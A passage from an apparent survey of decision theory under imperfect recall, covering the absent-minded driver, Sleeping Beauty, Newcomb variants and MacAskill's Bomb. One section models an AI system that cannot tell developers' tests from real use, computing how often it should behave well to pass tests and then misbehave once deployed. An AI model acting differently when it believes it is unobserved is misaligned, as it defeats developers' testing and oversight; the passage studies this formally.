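Cooper (2013), in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, draws a parallel with investment. Suppose an investor can keep her money in cash or buy an asset that is equally likely to quadruple in value or become worthless each year. If she carries all her money forward from year to year, her wealth grows fastest in the long run when she puts a third of it in the asset each year, a strategy known as the Kelly criterion.

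But this strategy isn't the best one for every investor. Suppose she receives a fresh $100 each year and spends whatever she gets back. Her returns then add up instead of multiplying. If she cares only about the total, she should put the whole $100 in the asset each year, because this brings in $200 a year on average instead of $133. Even an investor who reinvests may have reason to choose differently if she will need the money next year or is especially afraid of losses.

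A lineage's chance of survival might matter as well as its growth rate. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* distinguishes the two. In the example above, an all-dormant lineage never grows but never dies out, while a single founder that is active with probability 1/3 has a 1/6 chance of leaving no offspring in its first year. Someone who wanted above all to avoid extinction would choose dormancy.

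Selection explains why some types of organism become common, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to want what those types achieve. Someone who would rather have no children can choose perfectly well by her own standards, although she won't have descendants who inherit her way of choosing. Cooper has considered whether decision theory reduces to evolutionary biology, given how similar the mathematics of the two fields is. Deriving advice from this similarity would require a further argument that rational agents should aim at the growth of their lineage, or at something that reliably goes with it.

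## Can self-locating beliefs lead single acts to the best policy?

When Harsanyi's voters all vote with the best joint probability, none has reason to depart from it, even if she judges only her own act. Some decision theorists have looked for similar agreement between acts and policies for a single agent who can't tell her occasions of choice apart. The proof that acts and policies agree doesn't apply to her, because one entry in her policy determines several acts. But if she forms the right self-locating beliefs about which occasion she is facing, a rule that evaluates single acts may allow her to follow the best policy.

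### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who sits in a bar planning her trip home. To get home, which is worth 4 to her, she has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If she passes both exits, she has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed another.

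If she plans to exit, she will do so at the first opportunity and get 0. If she plans to continue, she will get 1. She can do better by leaving it to chance. Suppose she continues with probability p at each exit. She then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. She has to randomise separately at each exit, as the members of a lineage do, because tossing one coin in the bar would only settle whether she takes the first exit or goes to the motel.

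The difficulty arises when she reaches an exit. Suppose first that she can't randomise and has planned to continue. She will pass both exits, so when she reaches one, she thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 she will get by continuing. Yet she already knew in the bar that she would reach an exit, and her preferences haven't changed.

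Being able to randomise doesn't remove the conflict. Let α be her credence that she is at the first exit. If she supposes that she will continue with probability p at this exit and at any later one, she expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = (7α − 3)/6α, or at 0 if that is negative. This equals 2/3 only if she is certain that she is at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein find that certainty unreasonable. Under her plan she reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so the natural value of α is 3/5. The best p is then 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8, while keeping to the plan seems to be worth 1.6. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 on every trip would get only 1 on average.

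Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because two plausible principles conflict. One is that an agent who has chosen the best plan needn't reconsider it unless her information or preferences change. The other is that she should always maximise expected utility given her present beliefs.

### Choosing at one exit only

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry reply that planning and acting involve different considerations, but these don't conflict. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein write that, under this reply, the driver controls only her present act. If she is at the first exit, she has to predict what she will do at the second.

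Suppose she expects to continue with probability 2/3 whenever she reaches an exit, and gives the first and second exits credences of 3/5 and 2/5. Exiting now is worth

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

If she continues from the first exit, she will continue again with probability 2/3 and exit with probability 1/3, which is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If she continues from the second, she gets 1. Continuing now is therefore worth

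3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

She is indifferent, so CDT permits her to do whatever her randomising device selects.

The same calculation works for any p. An agent who expects to continue with probability p gives the first exit a credence of 1/(1 + p), and for her, continuing is better than exiting by

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of V(p), and the denominator is the number of exits she can expect to reach. She prefers to continue if p is below 2/3 and to exit if p is above 2/3. She is content with her policy only at p = 2/3, which is also the best policy.

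The earlier calculation mistakenly counted her choice at the second exit twice, once as a possible present act and again as a consequence of continuing from the first exit. Correcting this removes the apparent paradox, but her indifference gives her no positive reason to use a probability of 2/3 rather than simply exit.

### Sleeping Beauty

The driver's credences of 3/5 and 2/5 depend on a disputed way of forming self-locating beliefs. The dispute is usually about the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

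Halfers answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking seems to give her no new information about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3 because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give general versions of both views. Let I be everything the agent can observe on an occasion. Thirding gives each occasion h that fits I the credence

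P(h) / (expected number of occasions that fit I)

Halfing assigns credences to complete histories, from the beginning of the problem to its end. If a history z includes at least one occasion that fits I, its credence is

P(z) / P(at least one occasion fits I)

Thirding therefore gives more weight to histories in which she faces the situation repeatedly, and halfing does not.

Neither view by itself determines what Beauty should do. Suppose that on each waking she can accept a bet that wins some amount if the coin landed heads and loses $2 if it landed tails. If she always accepts, she bets once after heads and twice after tails. With a prize of $3, that policy is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 4 = −$0.50. With a prize of $5 it is worth $0.50. The expected value of accepting on a single waking depends on both her credence in heads and whether she counts her other waking:

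| | Prize of $3 | Prize of $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of accepting, from the prior | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| CDT with thirding | −$0.33 | $0.33 |
| EDT with halfing | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| CDT with halfing | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| EDT with thirding | −$1.67 | −$1.00 |

A causal agent counts a loss of only $2 after tails, since accepting now doesn't cause her to accept on the other day. Thirding compensates by giving tails twice the weight of heads. An evidential agent takes her choice as evidence that she chooses the same way on both days, so she counts a loss of $4 and needs no extra weight. CDT with halfing ignores one of the two bets and so accepts when the prize is $3, while EDT with thirding allows for the second bet twice and so refuses when the prize is $5.

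The pairing of EDT with halfing works for the driver too. She reaches at least one exit on every trip, so reaching one doesn't change the probabilities of the three outcomes. If she supposes that whatever p she adopts now also governs the other exit, the expected value of choosing p is 4p − 3p². This is the same calculation she made in the bar, so she again chooses 2/3. The causal driver reaches the same policy by a different calculation.

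These results give an agent who accepts CDT a practical reason to be a thirder, and one who accepts EDT a practical reason to be a halfer. They don't show which credence in heads is correct, since someone could hold that credences should depend only on evidence.

### The charity and the deciders

A similar problem can arise without memory loss. A contributor to LessWrong who writes as Psy-Kosh devised a case in which several ordinary people choose in separate rooms. Suppose there are ten of them and a sponsor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks one person at random to be a decider. If it lands tails, he picks nine. He asks every decider to say yes or no, and then gives money to a charity that they all care about:

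| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| Every decider says yes | $100 | $1,000 |
| Every decider says no | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | Not possible | $0 |

On the prior probabilities, a joint policy of saying yes is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 1,000 = $550, and a policy of saying no is worth $700. But someone who learns that she is a decider should become 90 per cent confident of tails, because she had a 0.9 chance of being picked after tails and a 0.1 chance after heads. Halfers and thirders can agree about this, because the sponsor might not have picked her. If she assumes that all the deciders will answer alike, saying yes now seems to be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $910, so she seems to have reason to abandon the policy of saying no.

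The gap between the two answers can be very large. The forum post *SUDT* describes a version with a million people and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.001. If it lands heads, everyone is asked which side it landed on, and if it lands tails, only one randomly chosen person is asked. Humanity survives only if every answer is right. Anyone who is asked should put the odds of heads at about 1,000 to 1, but a policy of answering "heads" saves humanity with probability 0.001, while answering "tails" saves it with probability 0.999.

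The figure of $910 is misleading for the same reason as the result of combining EDT with thirding. After tails, nine deciders each count the whole donation as the result of their own answer. A commenter on *SUDT* objects to a similar calculation on the grounds that each person is responsible for only a small part of the decision. Suppose each of the nine controlled a ninth of the donation after tails. Saying yes would then add $300 / 9, or about $33, after tails and lose $600 after heads. At a decider's updated credences, saying yes is worth 0.9 × 33.33 − 0.1 × 600 = −$30, so a causal decider would say no, which is also the better answer at the prior credences.

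The rule about disagreement makes things harder, because the value of her answer now depends on what the other deciders say:

| What she expects the others to say | Value of yes | Value of no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $910 | $70 |
| No | $10 | $700 |

If she expects the others to say no, she should say no, which both follows the best policy and maximises her present expected utility. But if she expects them to say yes, she should say yes. Ten causal agents who all expect yes will therefore each say yes, much like two Hi-Lo players who both choose Low, and their policy will raise $150 less on average. Revising their credences about the coin wouldn't help, because those credences are already correct.

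Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory avoids the problem by not using self-locating probabilities. An agent first works out which other decisions will match hers. She then chooses as if she controlled all of them, and weights the possible worlds by their prior probabilities. A decider who follows this theory compares $550 with $700 and says no.

In Sleeping Beauty, what anthropic decision theory recommends depends on what Beauty values. If she wants the most money in total, she refuses the bet with a $3 prize, because accepting it is worth −$0.50. If she instead cares about the average result per waking, accepting is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = $0.50, and she behaves like a causal halfer. The question of how much weight to give tails has become one of how much two wakings matter. The theory gives the deciders the right answer only because it has them choose jointly, so it doesn't show that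 they would have reached that answer by choosing separately.

### Why a satisfied agent may have a worse policy

Tewolde and colleagues call a policy an equilibrium for a decision rule if an agent who expects to follow the policy has no reason, under that rule, to deviate from it in any situation she might reach. They show that every best policy is an equilibrium for EDT with halfing, and that every such equilibrium is also one for CDT with thirding.

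An agent who uses EDT with halfing considers changing what her policy prescribes in one situation, every time that situation arises. Her expected gain is the resulting rise in the policy's prior value, divided by the probability of reaching the situation. If no policy is better than hers, no such change can help. An agent who uses CDT with thirding considers changing her act on one occasion only. As with the driver, her expected gain is proportional to the slope of the policy's prior value as she makes that act slightly more likely. At the best policy, this slope cannot be positive for any small change available to her.

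A policy that CDT endorses need not be the best one, because improving on it may require changing the act on several occasions at once. Suppose the highway has three exits, home is at the third and worth 6, and every other outcome is worth 0. A driver whose policy is always to exit gets 0. If she considers continuing just this once, she predicts that she will take the second exit and still get 0, so she has no reason to change under CDT. She does have a reason under EDT, because she supposes that she would act the same way at every exit. Continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit is worth 6 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 8/9.

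EDT can also leave an agent with a bad policy if improving it requires changing her acts in two or more situations that she can tell apart. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that amounts to playing Hi-Lo with oneself. An agent chooses left or right, forgets her choice, and then chooses again. She gets 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times and nothing otherwise. If she expects to choose left on the other occasion, she should choose left on this one. Replacing the 2 with a million wouldn't change that, so an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. UDT1 has the same weakness.

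### How hard it is to find a good policy

Comparing complete policies, as UDT1.1 requires, would avoid such traps but can take a lot of computation. An agent who remembers everything can find her best policy reasonably fast by working backwards. If she forgets, a policy's prior value is a polynomial in the probabilities of her acts, such as 4p − 3p², and she has to find its highest point. With many situations and acts, the polynomial may also have many lower peaks.

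In their 2023 article, Tewolde and colleagues showed that merely deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is NP-hard. This means that a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows one. The result holds even for some problems with a single kind of situation and only three steps. Finding an equilibrium for CDT with thirding is easier, because the agent can improve her policy by small steps until no small step helps. The 2024 article fills in the case of EDT. For a single agent who wants an answer to very high precision, the results are:

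| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a policy can reach a given value | NP-complete |
| Find an EDT equilibrium | PLS-complete, if the number of acts in each situation is bounded |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems that an agent can solve by repeated local improvement, although she may need an impractical number of steps. Computer scientists believe that CLS is the smaller class. She can quickly find an approximate CDT equilibrium, and also an approximate EDT equilibrium if the number of acts in each situation is bounded. Working out what the best policy can achieve is still hard even then.

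With several forgetful players, an EDT equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one exists is believed to be harder than any problem in NP. A CDT equilibrium always exists, and finding one is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. The 2024 article therefore raises the question of whether CDT is better suited to agents with limited computing power.

That advantage is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 article also shows that deciding whether any CDT equilibrium reaches a given value is NP-hard. An agent may be able to find a policy she has no reason to change, but in general she can't quickly find out whether a much better one exists.

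### Tests on 61 problems

How often this matters in practice is partly an empirical question. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 61 test problems, some with millions of possible histories and partial histories. In some, an agent looks for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, but has to forget anyone it finds unsuitable. Others concern an AI system that can't tell its developers' simulated tests from real use. The rest are randomly generated.

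In a simple problem of the last kind, the system gets 10 for behaving badly in real use and 1 for behaving well. Before each possible test, the developers run it with probability 4/5, up to a maximum of two tests. If the system behaves badly in a test, they never deploy it and it gets 0. If it behaves well with probability g, its policy is worth

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g)

The first factor is its chance of passing every test. The best policy is to behave well about 55 per cent of the time, which is worth about 2.43. But always behaving badly, which is worth 2, is also a CDT equilibrium. A system that expects to behave badly has a credence of 0.8 that it is in a test. Behaving well just this once is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, because even if the system passes this test, it will probably fail the next. Behaving badly is worth more, at 0.2 × 10 = 2.

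The 2026 study compared Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the best policy, with methods that look only for CDT equilibria. One of these, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that improves it fastest. Another, regret matching, keeps a running total of how much better each act would have done than the current policy and chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals. A variant, regret matching plus, resets negative totals to zero.

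| Method | Finished | Matched the best value any method found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive form of gradient descent | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching plus | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Most runs had a four-hour limit. Gurobi finished only on small problems, and on those the paper lists, the other methods also reached the best policy. On a simulation problem with about four million nodes, gradient descent took 45 minutes and regret matching plus took seven. Regret matching also needs no tuning, whereas the gradient descent results come from the best of several settings.

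These results suggest that bad equilibria are less common than the theory allows. But the best value is unknown for most of the large problems, so the results don't show that the equilibria were usually best. On one random problem with about 35,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 1.00 before its time ran out, while the other methods typically settled between 0.92 and 0.95. The study also includes a constructed example where both gradient descent and regret matching end up arbitrarily far below the best policy.

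### Newcomb's problem with a simulated agent

So far, the agent's other occasions of choice have really been hers, or have belonged to people just like her. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, try to extend the method to predictors. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. Suppose she gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is the real agent, it costs her $1,000. For a causal agent who cares about what the real agent receives, taking one box is therefore better by

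½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500

Halfing and thirding give different results when the predictor is less reliable. Suppose he fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if she takes one box and 0.25 if she takes both. Under the prior, the expected value of taking one box is $750,000, and that of taking both is $251,000. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the box with probability 1/2, and if it lands tails, he simulates her and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box.

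This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one choice after heads and two after tails. Thirding gives her a credence of 1/3 that she is the simulation, and halfing gives her 1/4. The advantage of taking one box is then:

thirding: 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 ≈ $332,667

halfing: 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 1,000 = $249,250

Halfing and thirding both favour one box, but only thirding always agrees with the prior. She can expect to make 1.5 choices, and multiplying that by the thirder's expected gain of $332,667 per choice gives $499,000, the difference between the two policies. If the prize were $2,500 instead of $1,000,000, taking one box would still be the better policy, by $250. A causal thirder would take one box, but a causal halfer would take both.

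Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might reason this way even if the predictor doesn't simulate her. If something is certain to act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself. This is the most contestable step, because a predictor might rely on a questionnaire, and it is hard to see how she could wonder whether she is a questionnaire. On their account, she determines either the prediction or her physical act and doesn't know which. FDT doesn't require her to be unsure who she is, because it treats her as determining both together.

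### Which predictions the method can handle

Cooper and colleagues ask what kinds of dependence on the agent this method can handle. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin, Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she herself cooperates with probability p, then Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

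F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would be six simulations in all, so under thirding Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is one of them. CDT then permits three policies:

| Probability of cooperating | Prior value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
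| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best, but the one in the middle row is the worst of all possible policies. Dorothea is unlikely to stay with the middle policy, because she would prefer to cooperate if she expected to cooperate slightly more often, and to defect if she expected to cooperate slightly less often. Always defecting is stable, though, because CDT gives her no reason to change.

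An exact model with a fixed number of simulations is possible only if the dependence is a polynomial that one can write with no negative coefficients in the probabilities of the agent's acts. F(p) qualifies once one writes it in terms of both p and 1 − p. Other kinds of dependence require weaker methods:

- If the dependence is continuous, so that small changes in her policy never make the prediction jump, one can approximate it more and more closely by adding simulations. The best policies in these models approach the best policies in the original problem.
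- If it is also differentiable, so that it has a definite slope at every policy, one can model only the effects of small changes to the policy she expects to follow. The best policy is then always among those that CDT permits.

In the differentiable case, she can also do without simulations. Cooper and colleagues define a rule under which the more strongly a process responds to her policy, the more credence she gives to being that process. This rule permits the same policies as the simulation models.

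The method can fail when a small change in the agent's probabilities flips the prediction. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent's probability of taking one box is at least 1/2. Her best policy is to take one box with probability exactly 1/2, which is worth $1,000,500. CDT permits this only if she is indifferent between her acts. If she is the real agent, taking both boxes gains her $1,000, so the chance that she is part of the prediction has to offset this gain exactly. Credences that offset it for a prize of $1,000,000 would not offset it for $2,000,000, so her beliefs about who she is would have to depend on the size of the prize, even though the best policy is the same.

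Cooper and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in one problem with discontinuous dependence, CDT doesn't permit the best policy under any theory of self-locating beliefs that meets two reasonable conditions. The first is that the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and expects that copy to do what she does. The second is that she gives no credence to being in situations that her policy rules out. They also show that the method can fail if processes that depend on the agent don't randomise independently on each occasion.

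### What agreement between the rules achieves

Critics usually object that resolute choice requires passing up acts with higher present expected utility. The absent-minded driver can keep to the best policy without ever doing so, provided that her self-locating beliefs suit her decision theory. But an act-level rule doesn't select that policy for her. In the charity problem, a decider who expects everyone to say yes needs a reason from outside that rule to consider saying no, and comparing joint policies provides one.

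The agreement also depends on how policies are valued, and Cooper and colleagues value them evidentially. A causal comparison of policies still favours taking both boxes if the prediction came first. In that case, a causal agent who takes one box because she might be part of the prediction agrees with the evidential policy-level rule but not with the causal one.

The same reasoning can even lead a causal agent to pay the counterfactual mugger. Suppose that after heads, the predictor simulates her being told that the coin landed tails. When she hears this, under thirding she should give a credence of 1/2 to being the simulation. Paying is then worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, the same as its expected value before the coin toss. But she pays because she doubts that the coin landed tails. If she were certain that it did and that she was the real agent, she would keep the $100 under CDT but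 still pay under an updateless rule.

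## Do outcomes that did not occur still give reasons?

If an agent is certain that the coin landed tails and that she isn't a simulation, but still pays the counterfactual mugger, she accepts a loss because her policy does well in a branch that she knows never happened. Paying and refusing may both seem tolerable when only $100 is at stake, but William MacAskill has devised a case in which following the policy leads to a much greater loss.

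### MacAskill's Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs her $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her to find out which box she would take. He put a bomb in Left if he expected her to take Right, and otherwise left it empty. He makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. A note from him explains that he predicted Right and so put in the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again. (The $100 has to stand for some small loss, since money would be useless to her.)

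Let D be the loss, in dollars, that would be as bad for her as burning to death. Suppose that the simulation also saw a bomb in Left, and that she would take Left for free if she found it empty. Judged from the prior, her two policies for the case where she sees a bomb are worth:

take Left anyway: −D / 10²⁴

take Right: about −100

With the first policy she will almost certainly find Left empty and pay nothing, while with the second she will almost certainly find the bomb and pay $100. The first policy is better unless D is above 10²⁶ dollars, so FDT and UDT recommend Left. Once she has seen the bomb, Left costs her D and Right costs her $100, so CDT and EDT recommend Right.

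MacAskill thinks this refutes FDT. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of the outcome of every act should choose the act with the best outcome. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything she observes by saying that a similar principle would cover near certainty. If D is $1 billion, for example, the agent does better to take Right if the chance that the bomb is real is above one in ten million. Schwarz makes a related complaint about transparent Newcomb, where under FDT it is irrelevant that the agent can see the million.

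The extreme numbers may distort our reactions. A real person who was set on taking Left and then saw a bomb should suspect that someone had misinformed her about the predictor, because almost any explanation is more likely than a one-in-10²⁴ mistake. Suppose instead that the predictor is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and that the bomb is a trap that costs $200. Taking Left regardless is worth −$2 in advance, and taking Right on seeing the trap is worth −$99. After she sees the trap, Left costs $200 and Right costs $100. Anyone who would take Left here but not in Bomb is probably reacting to the size of the loss, because the two cases have the same structure.

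The best defence of taking Right is that taking Left would help nobody. The predictor is dead, no one will learn what she did, and it is too late to save the $100 that her policy was supposed to save. She can accept that Left was the better policy and still see no benefit in burning.

Abram Demski, a researcher who writes about decision theory, defends Left in the discussion of MacAskill's essay by replying that the agent is judging a good gamble by its result. He compares her to a gambler who bets at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and complains that the bet was unreasonable. But the gambler can't withdraw her bet after seeing the result, whereas the agent can still decline the box. Demski could answer that someone who would withdraw never had such good odds, because the predictor would have foreseen it. That is true, but it only shows that the agent would have been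 better off as someone who doesn't withdraw, which an act-level theorist already accepts.

MacAskill also objects to judging choices by the prior at all. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He thinks that judging by her prior would mean choosing avocado. Demski points out that the policy of choosing whichever she turns out to like is better by that same prior. Demski is right, because a policy can depend on what the agent learns, which is also why an updateless agent still listens to the weather forecast.

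### Who receives the benefit

Demski distinguishes two kinds of case in which an agent might choose updatelessly. In "all-upside" cases, doing so makes her better off in her actual situation. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out a simpler predictor's prediction. If she treats the prediction as a known fact, she will take both boxes, and the predictor can foresee this without simulating her in detail. An agent who chooses her policy without relying on the prediction takes one box and gets the million.

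In "mixed-upside" cases, such as counterfactual mugging, only other possible versions of the agent benefit, and by the time she pays, she no longer believes they exist. Whether her policy brings any benefit therefore depends on the prior.

Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't fit neatly into either group. He benefits from being someone who pays, but he has already received the benefit when he has to pay for it:

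| Case | Who benefits | When |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Simulates Predictor | The agent who gives up the $1,000 | After she chooses |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | The traveller who pays | Before he chooses |
| Counterfactual mugging after tails | Only her counterpart after heads | Never, in her branch |
| Bomb after a mistaken prediction | Only her counterparts who find Left empty | Never, in her branch |

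Refusing blackmail can belong with the last two cases. *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* quotes a remark that FDT agents refuse because of what refusing does in a world without the blackmail, even though their observations rule that world out. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay. He will seldom threaten an agent who would refuse, but if he misjudges her, refusing brings her only the harm he threatened. Refusing may still seem more sensible than taking the bomb, perhaps because we imagine it deterring later blackmailers. If it did, she would benefit herself, and an act-level theorist could recommend refusing too.

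Someone could limit the policy-level rule to cases where the agent who makes the sacrifice also benefits. Gauthier's test comes close to this, since under it the hitchhiker should keep his promise but nobody has to pay the mugger. Demski thinks a theory could handle all-upside cases updatelessly without doing the same for mixed-upside ones. He suggests that the two may need different mechanisms, because the gains in all-upside cases are more objective. This position avoids Bomb, but anyone who uses it to defend paying the driver still has to explain why a benefit already received gives the hitchhiker a reason to pay now.

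### Caring about one's own future in particular

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees, and Wei Dai points out in a comment on the essay that the answer can depend on it. If the simulation sees that Left is empty, it takes Left, so the predictor should leave Left empty. An agent who finds a bomb there knows that the predictor has made a mistake. Taking Right in that situation doesn't affect the prediction, so UDT also recommends Right.

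If the simulation sees a bomb, UDT recommends Left, but the agent can no longer tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Dai considers an agent who cares specifically about her own future. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist whatever she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her. If she is the real person, Left will burn her. She should therefore take Right.

UDT can't represent such values, because its utility function ranks complete histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". In Dai's view, this effectively makes the agent altruistic towards her copies. He thinks people plausibly have these self-regarding values, though there seems to be no need to give them to an AI system.

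Another commenter objects that even a selfish agent would want to commit to Left before she opened her eyes. Dai replies that she can say she made no such commitment, and he doesn't know how to answer her without showing that her values are wrong. The commenter then suggests she could adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only the copies who saw it. UDT would then recommend Right, but Dai points out that she would have given up her original values for a different kind of selfishness.

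Now suppose she cares about what happens to the real person, whether she is that person or the simulation. If she expects to take Left on seeing a bomb, then under thirding she should be almost certain that she is the simulation, because the real person hardly ever sees one. The simulation's taking Left keeps the real box empty, so even a causal agent has reason to take Left. But if she expects to take Right, she is equally likely to be the real person or the simulation, and saving $100 isn't worth an even chance of burning. As in Hi-Lo, either policy is stable once she expects to follow it.

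Caring about copies is not enough, however, if she knows that she is the real person. The simulation has then finished, the bomb is in the box, and even a perfect altruist can see that burning would help nobody. To have a reason to take Left, she must also give weight to histories that she knows are not actual:

| What she values | She might be the simulation | She knows she is the real person |
|---|---|---|
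| Her own future | Right | Right |
| What happens to the real person, whoever she is | Left or Right, depending on which she expects to choose | Right |
| All possible histories, weighted by the prior | Left | Left |

Dai's point about selfishness concerns the difference between the first two rows, while MacAskill's original case, which stipulates certainty, concerns the second and third. Someone could reject selfishness altogether and still take Right in MacAskill's case.

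### Acts, plans and agents as separate questions

Some authors think the two sides are answering different questions. MacAskill argues that we can evaluate acts, characters, rules and decision procedures separately, and suggests applying expected utility to each. In the causal version of this view, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example because others can tell what sort of person you are. He thinks FDT makes most sense as an account of the best procedure to follow, in which case it doesn't compete with CDT as an account of the best act.

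Cole Wyeth makes a similar proposal in *Action Theory Is Not Policy Theory Is Not Agent Theory*, and restates it in *What Makes a Theory of Intelligence Useful?*. Action theory is about the best act, policy theory is about the best policy when the environment may read that policy directly, and agent theory is about the best way to build an agent physically, including the limits on its computing power. These theories may be useful to different people. Wyeth notes that a theory of the best possible agent might imply that humans should rewire their brains completely, which would not help someone who has to make a decision with her existing brain.

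For someone who evaluates everything causally, Bomb then has several answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What should she do when she sees the bomb? | Take Right |
| What should she plan before the predictor runs his simulation? | Take Left even if she sees a bomb |
| What should she plan after he has run it? | Take Right if she sees a bomb |
| What kind of agent should someone build before he runs it? | One that takes Left |

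These answers are consistent and explain why Left can seem attractive, but they don't fully reconcile the two sides. The predictor is long dead, so no plan the agent makes now can cause him to leave the box empty. A causal evaluation of her present plans therefore favours Right, while UDT favours Left at any time.

She also has only one choice to make. If she can still take either box, an answer about what she should have planned doesn't settle which one she should take. The conciliatory view then implies that she should take Right, so it is a version of the act-level view that allows people to value policies for other purposes. In the discussion of MacAskill's essay, Demski objects to separating the levels like this. He thinks the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should prescribe the best acts.

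### What counts as a decision problem

Demski develops this objection in the essay *Coherent Care*. He starts with a "decision-point", which consists of an agent's beliefs and values at a moment and the acts open to her. For someone who thinks of decision theory as advice, a decision problem consists only of these things. On this view, the predictor's error rate in Bomb is irrelevant, because the agent is choosing between certain death and a $100 charge.

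Demski prefers to think like a designer. A decision procedure is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act. A decision problem is a function that takes a procedure and returns a history, possibly with some randomness, of what happens when a designer puts the procedure in the situation described. The problem may run the procedure at several decision-points to produce this history, as the predictor does in his simulation, but it may not read the procedure's code. We can then compare procedures by the expected utility they achieve.

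On this definition, some procedures don't fit some problems. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, which causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and that 80 per cent of people with the lesion smoke and 20 per cent of people without it do. A smoker then has an 80 per cent chance of having the lesion. But if everyone follows CDT and enjoys smoking, they all smoke, and only half of the smokers have the lesion. A CDT agent who believes she has an 80 per cent chance of having it is therefore mistaken. Demski thinks it is unfair to judge a procedure by the results of false beliefs built into the problem, so he requires decision problems to be calibrated, which he defines in two ways.

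Observation calibration requires that each time the procedure runs and receives an observation o, its probabilities equal the true probabilities given o. The definition allows a predictor to run the procedure on an observation that never occurs in reality. Subjective-state calibration requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate across all the runs of the problem in which she has those beliefs, including runs where only a simulation has them.

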